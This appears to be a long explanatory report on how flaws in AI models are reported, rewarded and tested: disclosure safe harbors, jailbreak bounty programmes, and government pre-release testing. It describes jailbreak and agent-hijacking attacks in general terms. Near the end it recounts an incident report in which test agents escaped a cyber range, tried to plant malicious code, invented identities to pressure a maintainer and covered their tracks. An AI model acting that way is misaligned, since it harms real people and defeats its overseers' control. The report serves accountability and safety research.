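- It considers the research authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- It waives any terms of use that would prohibit the research, but only for that research.
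- If someone else takes legal action, it will make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, report promptly and avoid harming users. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, which is more than twice the EU Code's normal limit of 30 business days.

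The main concern in the 2024 paper was who judges good faith. Researchers can't rely much on a promise that the company can withdraw at its sole discretion. Longpre and Appel propose that a company should refrain from legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This favours the researcher in unclear cases, though the company still writes the rules.

The wording has large gaps. A company can give up its own right to sue, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some places it is a crime to generate certain content, especially images and video, even to test a model. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that "good-faith security research should not be charged", but the 2024 paper suggested that guaranteed protection might need a statute. The most useful reports cover flaws that affect several developers, but these are also the riskiest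 to prepare because one company's promise does not bind another. A researcher who wants to know whether a flaw affects three developers needs permission from all three.

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. The 2024 paper therefore also proposes a "technical safe harbor", under which companies would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, issue them access keys, and take responsibility for any misuse of those keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could offer a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. The paper acknowledges that a company could undermine the first option by choosing only a few partners and excluding its critics.

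### The Disclosure Coordination Center

Longpre and colleagues call a flaw transferable if models with similar training data or designs share it. A developer that receives a report of such a flaw has little reason to warn its competitors, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do.

Longpre and Appel would give this job to an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would receive reports and send them to everyone who can help with a fix, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, application makers and government agencies. It would also set the period before publication and help settle requests for more time. Recipients might subscribe by topic. In an example from *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Meta follows reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its own models, while a government agency follows those on cybersecurity.

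An invented case shows how this might work. Maya, an independent researcher, finds that developer A's chatbot sometimes writes messages impersonating a bank, which it should refuse to do. It complies with 46 of her 200 requests, or 23%. She then tries 50 requests each on the chatbots of developers B and C. B's chatbot complies 9 times and C's twice. Company D runs a shopping assistant on B's model, but Maya has never heard of it. The proposal leaves the order and dates to the Center, so those below are only one possibility.

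- **Day 0.** Maya completes the form. She knows of no victims, but a criminal could use the flaw, so the form classes it as a vulnerability. She names the three models, gives the three success rates and says she intends to publish in 90 days.
- **Day 2.** After a first check, the Center sends the full report to A, B and C simultaneously. If A heard first and changed its chatbot, an attentive criminal might notice the change, work out the flaw and exploit it against the other two. The Center also asks Maya for more tests on C's model, since 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.
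- **Day 5.** D subscribes to notices about B's model. The Center warns D that its assistant may write fraudulent messages and suggests a temporary filter. D does not receive Maya's prompts, because it can add a filter without them and every extra copy could leak. A government agency that follows cybersecurity reports gets the same short warning.
- **Day 40.** A and B release fixes, and D tests its assistant with B's new version. C is retraining its model and wants to postpone publication until day 120. The Center discusses this with Maya, and they settle on day 104.
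- **Day 104.** Maya publishes her findings. The Center adds the flaw to a public record, along with what each company did about it.

The frequency figures matter most for C, whose staff could easily try the prompts a few times, see nothing wrong and reject the report.

Maya needed only ordinary black-box access, and no company chose her. C has no duty to fix anything, which is the proposal's weak point. The prospect of publication on day 104 is the main pressure on C, as publication often is in software security. Longpre and Appel also do not say who would run the Center or pay for it. If the developers funded it, they might gain influence over how long a flaw stays secret.

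### Who decides whether something is a flaw

B might reply that its model is a raw component for other companies to build on, and that preventing fraud is those companies' job. The Center, as Longpre and Appel describe it, has no clear way to settle this, but an earlier framework does.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer states both in a model card, a public document describing what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope section also lists known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

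A reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and argues that they contradict the card. The developer first checks that the samples show what the reporter claims, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It may also object that the samples are unrepresentative. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may ask for confidential data that the reporter cannot see. If the data do not refute the report, the panel can recognise the flaw and start the repair process. Once a report succeeds, an automatic check repeats the test on later versions in case the flaw returns.

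Under this framework, B might win, because Maya's report is out of scope if B states in its card that the model has no protection against misuse. D could still lose, because the card for its shopping assistant presumably does not allow for bank fraud. The same behaviour would then be a flaw in the application rather than the underlying model, and D would have to fix it.

This gives clearer answers than the 2025 proposal, but it rewards developers for promising little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive model card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for a Mistral model, which gives a reporter little to hold the company to. They propose a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for some purpose, that purpose comes within scope even if the developer never mentioned it. They don't set the threshold, and a panel would have to decide borderline cases.

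The 2025 proposal avoids the incentive problem by accepting reports of every kind of flaw. FLARE-AI's definition includes violations of "implicit" policies, so a company can't avoid reports by publishing a model card that promises little. But the company can still call the reported behaviour acceptable. Disputes about political bias would be especially hard to settle, since the reporter may have picked the examples to make a point. Combining the two schemes seems better than using either alone. The combined scheme would keep intake open, send disputed cases to a panel, and have the Center pass on whatever the panel confirms. Cattell and colleagues tested their panel at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024.

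### Floods, leaks and bad actors

A system that makes reporting easy will also attract bad reports. Security researchers warned the FLARE-AI team that people could flood the system with near-identical reports in which only a few words of the prompt differ. They suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning, but the team does not list this among the changes it made. Sending each report to several recipients multiplies the problem, because 1,000 weak reports sent to five organisations leave their staff with 5,000 to read in total.

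Reports would be more useful if they included how often a flaw occurs, because developers learn almost nothing from one wrong answer. Cattell and colleagues illustrate this with spam filters, which everyone expects to miss some emails. But frequency is optional in FLARE-AI, and requiring it would put off ordinary users, who won't run a prompt 200 times. A Center could group similar reports and ask for statistics only when a group looks serious. This would take paid staff, and the question of funding is still unanswered.

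Publication can also help attackers. The 90-day embargo reduces this risk, but each additional recipient could leak the details, and a collection of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for hackers. FLARE-AI addresses this by storing no reports by default. The reporter creates a file and decides who gets it. The Center could not do the same, because it would have to keep reports to track embargoes and repairs. In Kaminsky's case, the details leaked two weeks before he planned to publish them, so the Center would need a plan for early publication as well as good security.

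Critics may also fear that attackers will claim to be researchers. The legal safe harbor gives such attackers little protection, because it covers only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. Anyone who committed fraud or published private data could not show this. HackerOne expressly excludes research for extortion and refers disagreements over good faith to common practice in security research. Some cases would still be doubtful.

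The technical safe harbor is harder to defend. When a company sees someone repeatedly trying to get past its safeguards, it can't tell at that moment whether the person is a researcher, and an exemption from suspension could give an attacker more time. Approving researchers in advance solves much of this problem but excludes people without the support of a university or nonprofit, such as artists and hobbyists. Anyone can appeal a suspension, but researchers have no access while they wait for a decision. Prior approval seems justified for the most dangerous subjects despite this exclusion, while appeals should be enough for research on bias or copyright.

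### What exists in late 2026

The form, FLARE-AI, is the most complete part of the proposal. It is open-source software with an online demonstration, and it produces a file that other organisations' systems can read. A reporter can download the file or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but this does not oblige them to act on the reports. FLARE-AI does not prepare submissions for regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

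There is little evidence yet about how well the proposal works. Security researchers used early versions of the reporting form to report flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues corrected confusing terms and added missing options. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations.

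The legal protections have been published, but each company is free to adopt or ignore them. No Disclosure Coordination Center appears to have opened, although a pilot was under discussion with possible partners in April 2025. FLARE-AI does part of the Center's work by suggesting recipients and forwarding reports, but nobody yet decides disputes or sets a common embargo for all recipients. FLARE-AI's developers list as future work the handling of flaws that spread from a model to the products built on it. For now, D would probably hear about Maya's discovery only if B passed on the warning.

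## Paying outsiders to find flaws: the 2024 DEF CON exercise and company bug bounties

The 2025 proposal encourages AI companies to pay for flaw reports. Software companies have long paid outsiders for valid reports through programmes called bug bounties, but mainly for security vulnerabilities, where the vendor can usually check whether a report is right. Paying for reports of flaws in a model's behaviour is harder, because someone must first decide whether the behaviour is a flaw.

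### The OLMo exercise

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. As McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues report in *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people took part. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

The organisers wrote a new model card for the event and deliberately made its claims too broad. It described OLMo as fit for all common uses of a language model, with a separate filter called WildGuard to stop harmful ones. Most participants prompted the model through a web page, then wrote a report arguing that its answers contradicted the card. A panel judged whether each flaw was significant, was supported by the evidence and violated the card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit only the failures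 and hide the times the model behaved well.

The panel came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked on OLMo's safety programme. The developer's side therefore judged the reports, without the independent appeal panel that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. Volunteers did help participants argue their case. Panel members also wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral account of their decisions. The participants were conference attendees who chose to take part, and most had black-box access and the model card to work from. The paper doesn't identify who funded the prizes.

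### Why the panel judged reports against the model card

The paper cites two cases in which lawyers submitted court filings containing precedents that a chatbot had made up. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so the idea of a vulnerability doesn't help much here. All language models make things up sometimes, and the false precedents could have been part of a known error rate or a sign of something worse. Telling which requires knowing what the developer had led people to expect.

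A model card provides that expectation. Suppose a card claims that a filter stops 95% of requests for malicious code. One request that gets through is consistent with the claim. If a participant rewrites 100 such requests as poems and 40 get through, the claim is wrong for poems, and the developer has to fix either the filter or the card.

One participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card's broad wording seemed to cover legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the report and resolved it by changing the card to exclude legal advice, as Cattell and colleagues' framework allows. The institute already had a document excluding legal advice, but participants had not seen it. McGregor and colleagues say the change makes similar harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, because the model could still give the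 same advice and many users never read a model card.

The paper suggests that developers could also list the uses they support and treat all others as unsupported. Customers would then know more clearly what the developer has tested, but outsiders would have fewer claims to challenge. The DEF CON organisers avoided that problem by deliberately overpromising, which a company with paying customers is unlikely to do.

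### What went wrong in judging

As hackers usually do, most participants looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. A typical report contained one prompt and one harmful answer. The panel returned most reports at the first check, most often because they showed a single example of a known weakness rather than a systematic flaw.

This frustrated people, so on the first day the panel introduced a $50 award for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 award for systematic failures. Participants then produced jailbreaks in bulk, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer objected to the original standard and later to the change, but went on to build more systematic cases. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. Because his total included a $1,000 bonus and several small awards, at most twelve of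 the 200 reports could have earned $500.

The organisers had also connected the filter wrongly. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it should have triggered a fixed refusal. Instead, it sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. The panel discovered this only while processing reports. Participants could not see the setting, so some were finding faults in the event's set-up rather than in the model or filter as designed.

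Other decisions depended on who was asking and where. A chemical formula that is harmless in a student's hands may help a poisoner, and a religious image may be illegal in some countries. Even with legal experts nearby, the panel found that judging each report was like doing a small peer review. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers consider prohibiting any use for which they can't judge reports. They also recommend filtering reporters by their record on a bounty platform. That would reduce the workload, but it could exclude people from outside security, who may be more likely to test something other than jailbreaks.

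### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each separated security bounties from bounties for dangerous model behaviour.

| Programme | Entry | Scope | Highest payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Open | Vulnerabilities in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Timing agreed with OpenAI |
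| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Open | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Same basic rules as the security programme |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreaks on biological risks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic security bounty | Open | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Not in the policy text | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
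| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |

In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum payment for reported security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, but ordinary awards stayed much lower. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* mentions a firm that received $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the base payment for a critical vulnerability to as much as $30,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

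The largest rewards require several bonuses at once. In an OpenAI example that Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reproduces, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new reward starts at $30,000 and adds compounding bonuses of 30% for a recent feature, 15% for a high-quality report and 15% for top loyalty status. A newcomer with an equally good report on an older feature would get $34,500.

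In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts some problems that are not security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports that it runs on Bugcrowd's platform, and Quinn reports a maximum reward of $7,500. It pays, for example, when an attacker's text hijacks a victim's AI agent and makes it leak private data, but only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a malicious web page that succeeds 30% of the time would still hijack about 300 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

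Both companies pay more for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get forbidden answers to a wide range of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got answers to five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses among them.

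Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000. Accepted researchers get free access to a version of the latest model with its live filters, and Anthropic grades how detailed and accurate the harmful answers they elicit are. The rising rewards may mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that Anthropic worries about them more.

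Anthropic's security bounty was private until May 2026, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne*. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and to take steps to fix confirmed vulnerabilities where feasible. Anthropic alone decides whether a vulnerability exists and, as in 2024, whether the researcher acted in good faith. A report that leads only to a warning in the documentation may earn $100, whereas the sole purpose of a report at DEF CON was to change the documentation.

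Both companies try to discourage the kind of bulk reporting that overwhelmed the $50 awards. Anthropic may close unproven reports from scanners or AI systems, and OpenAI pays extra for a reliable demonstration. The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated, according to Clubic.

### A report they accept and one they turn away

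Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI filed the kind of report that ordinary security programmes want. According to the *Wall Street Journal* account retold in Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*, they found a vulnerability in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, with help from Anthropic's Claude. It gave them login tokens that also worked on ChatGPT and on GitHub, where OpenAI keeps code. They got into an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository, proposed a change to the code as proof, and did not explore sensitive material. OpenAI investigated and fixed the vulnerabilities, and its staff could trace the route step by step and check that it was closed.

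If developer A followed OpenAI's rules, however, its security programme would reject reports about what the model writes. That would include the report from Maya, the invented researcher whose bank-impersonation messages worked on 23% of attempts. In an earlier version of its policy, OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It directed such reports to a feedback form and did not pay for them.

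The newer safety programme also excludes jailbreaks, but it may reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and the company can take "discrete remediation steps". Maya could meet the first condition, since the messages could help a fraudster. The second is harder to meet because fixing the flaw may mean retraining the model. Anthropic's security programme would also exclude her finding, though it gives an email address for safety problems. Her finding is too narrow for either company's private bounty and is unrelated to biology.

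### What the security bodies accept

Each publicly known software vulnerability on the CVE list has a number, so vendors and customers can be sure they mean the same one. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, including OpenAI for its own products. Under its policy, OpenAI (2025) generally numbers important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes, but not faults on its own servers. It excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations. The server rule makes sense for patching, because customers have nothing to install when OpenAI repairs its own machines, but it could keep the one-click takeover that earns $51,577 off the list.

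The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University helps when a researcher can't resolve a report with a vendor or when several vendors share a vulnerability. It normally publishes the vulnerability 45 days after first contacting the vendor, even if there is no fix. It mainly covers security, but in April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. This is close to what the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would do, at least for jailbreaks.

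The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information with the agency about cyberattacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, started an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Organisations submit accounts of real incidents, and a trusted group of contributors receives them in anonymised form.

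A chatbot that regularly gives the wrong dose of a children's medicine fits none of these well. The error is neither a vulnerability that the CVE list would number nor a cyberattack that CISA would handle. MITRE would have no incident to share until the chatbot harmed someone. The public AI Incident Database, which recorded both cases of invented precedents, also collects events after they happen. CERT's jailbreak note shows that an existing body can extend its remit, but covering a dosing error without an attacker would extend it much further. The developer may be the only one able to act on an early warning.

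### Do private bounties buy silence?

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme may say that it exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, or to describe the filters and models they tested. Anthropic may publish what they submit, and it chooses who gets in. Critics could reasonably say that it pays for silence as well as for jailbreaks. People outside the programme can publish what they find, but they get no reward and may lose their accounts.

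Keeping a jailbreak secret is easy to justify while it still works. Publishing a reliable way to get detailed help with biological weapons is dangerous, and users can't protect others by installing a patch. The test questions should also stay secret, since a leak would make them less useful for the next round.

These reasons don't justify a default ban on discussing repaired jailbreaks. Some old techniques may need to stay secret longer because people could adapt them, but Anthropic could decide that case by case. Publishing how many universal jailbreaks researchers found and how long the repairs took would help attackers very little.

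From January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days, instead of 90, to fix serious vulnerabilities that its models find before it publishes them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company argues that another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug. Someone else may well find the same jailbreak too, but the new deadlines generally don't apply to vulnerabilities that outsiders report to Anthropic. In its security policy, Anthropic supports outsiders' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no date for giving it.

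The confidentiality rules may do most harm when a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model. Anthropic promises in its security policy never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. The published rules of its jailbreak programme contain no such promise, so a participant who finds that a technique also works on ChatGPT apparently needs Anthropic's consent before warning OpenAI. Allowing confidential reports to other affected developers would fix this without making the jailbreak public.

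## Government institutes that test models before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models by agreement with the developers, often before release. They look for the same universal jailbreaks that private bounties pay for, but with far more access. Both started out as "AI Safety Institutes", and CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency.

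### One round of testing, from agreement to publication

A round of testing starts with a voluntary agreement. CAISI announced its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements cover testing before and after release, and the developers may supply models with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

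Joint work that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 shows the later steps. That May, AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without some of their guardrails, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts. AISI therefore had the "technical safe harbor" that independent researchers had requested in 2024.

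Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institutes could also see the filters' design, a record of known weaknesses, and the score a filter gave to each attempt. The scores let testers tell whether a failed attempt came close to succeeding, which an ordinary attacker can't see.

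The institutes then attacked the systems and reported their findings privately to the developers. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

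AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to more varied fixes. OpenAI responded by changing the product's engineering, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its filters. OpenAI doesn't say how long these fixes took, and Anthropic doesn't say how long any of its own took, so the one-day figure is a poor guide to how long it takes to fix a model's behaviour.

The testers tried again after each repair. AISI and OpenAI staff met roughly weekly until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. OpenAI reported that AISI considered the company's safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods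 that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary attackers before they succeeded.

Most of this account comes from the companies' own posts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed those posts and referred readers to them, as did NIST (2025). Neither company explains who makes the final decision on publication under the agreements. NIST's endorsement makes it unlikely that the companies exaggerated much, but neither post gives a full count of what the testers found or what remained unfixed. When Anthropic published its post, it was still using at least one recent universal jailbreak to improve its filters.

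### How government testers differ from private ones

OpenAI has also used private assessors since it launched GPT-4. Some run their own tests, others review OpenAI's methods, and experts in fields such as biology try out the model and judge how much it would help a novice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company invites the assessors and offers all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models. Some decline the compensation, which never depends on the results. Some assessors get early versions of a model, versions with fewer safeguards, or access to the model's chain of thought.

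In return, assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. In excerpts from its contracts, OpenAI's confidential information includes the assessor's own work and the outputs of any model version that is not public on the proposed publication date. An assessor who finds dangerous behaviour in an early version therefore needs written permission to describe it, even if OpenAI has released a later version, as long as the early one is not public. This gives OpenAI more control than a redaction right, which lets a company remove passages but not hold back the report. In another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets.

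Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, are among the assessors that have published under these terms, but readers can't tell what the review removed. OpenAI also makes no general promise to follow assessors' advice. It came close once, with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify. Before the release, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's experiments on how dangerous someone could make the model by further training. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

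Government institutes are publicly funded, so they don't have to be lenient with developers to keep earning fees. Their staff can also draw on classified knowledge of how hostile states and criminals operate, and Anthropic says governments have particular expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). But the institutes still have a reason to be lenient, because they depend on developers for access and a developer can refuse it.

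The institutes also cannot normally block a release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 on frontier AI expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for models, according to *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic is also voluntary. If either institute finds something alarming, it can warn the company and its own government, but the company decides what to do unless another law applies.

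The US institute also tried to divide the work with a private firm. Under a February 2025 agreement, it designs tests with Scale AI, which sells AI testing and evaluation. Scale runs the tests for developers, who choose whether to share the results with government institutes. This saves public money, but developers can keep bad results private.

### AISI's test runs of July 2026

AISI measures how well AI agents can hack by setting them challenges on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it compared a new range with an older one, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

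| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the change, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent also sent harmful files and misleading messages to real people. AISI found no evidence that this caused harm, but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

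Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates do not reliably predict how the models would behave elsewhere. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents were treating the exercise as fiction.

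AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions also broke out of the task. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive people or attack outside targets, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

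The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not receive its first alert until 28 July, when it stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the tests themselves. The tests were dangerous because they relied on the same access that makes government testing valuable. Companies face the same problem, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported breaches during their own tests that summer.

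AISI worked with GitHub, the site hosting the project, to remove what the agents had left there and notify users. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. It is also checking that each task has a legitimate solution and searching its past tests for similar behaviour. When it published the report, it was still settling the scope of an independent review with METR, a reviewer it picked itself, as the companies it tests do.

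### What the institutes agreed about reporting

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes institutes from ten governments, counting the EU as one. It dates from November 2024 and was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises the points of agreement that members listed in February 2026, after a meeting in San Diego. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and report the methods fully enough for others to repeat it in principle. Each evaluation should have its own description and an estimate of uncertainty, and non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. Members also agreed that evaluators should consider how a system performs in different languages, because a safeguard that works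 in one may fail in another.

The estimate of uncertainty matters when comparing models' scores. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

Members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including their tools and filters, as well as the models inside them, but did not agree on how to do this. They also left open whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, how evaluators should spend limited time and money, and how flexible a standard report form should be. They did not settle how much to publish when a full account of the method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

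The Canadian institute has since answered that last question by proposing that evaluators publish as much as they safely can, including any conflict of interest. They would give sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as governments, and tell the developer about the vulnerabilities. They would leave jailbreak methods and dangerous test questions out of public reports. They would also withhold a large share of ordinary test questions, because developers might train later models on them. By this standard, OpenAI and Anthropic were right to be vague about some attacks in their 2025 posts, but they should have said more about the number of tests and the uncertainty of the results.

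The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators around a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, and bring out a model's full ability. None of the points agreed in February addresses a developer's right to approve or withhold a report, though that right may affect what the public learns more than any rule on statistics.

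### CAISI in late 2026

In the United States, other agencies are mainly responsible for the newest government testing scheme. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the June executive order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers who take part would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework on time.

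The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't rely on developers' money, check the assessments. The added cost seems modest, since the centres it names already have secure facilities and government contracts.

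CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

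Two unnamed former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would find it hard to detect interference without published reports.

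The centre is still active, and in October it joined two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, in publishing ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies train or test AI agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include restricting agents to an approved list of network destinations, a control that AISI's July tests had lacked. The practices also include voluntarily sharing incidents and near misses with the centre and the NSA.

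The same month, Scale released the first test from its partnership with the centre, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised it as potentially dangerous.

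In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would give the centre a statutory basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI supports a stronger centre and wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents this as part of a case for a single national safety regime, which would also spare the company from separate state rules.

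Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked AP what role government testing has if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. CAISI gave a good example of that role in 2025, when it found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had already tested the product itself. It is hard to know whether the centre still finds such vulnerabilities while it does not publish its results.

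## The 2026 proposal for audits of AI companies

Government institutes mainly test models and their safeguards, and they see what the developer agrees to show them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors examine the whole company, including its confidential records, computing hardware and decision-making. A government-backed body would supervise the auditors.

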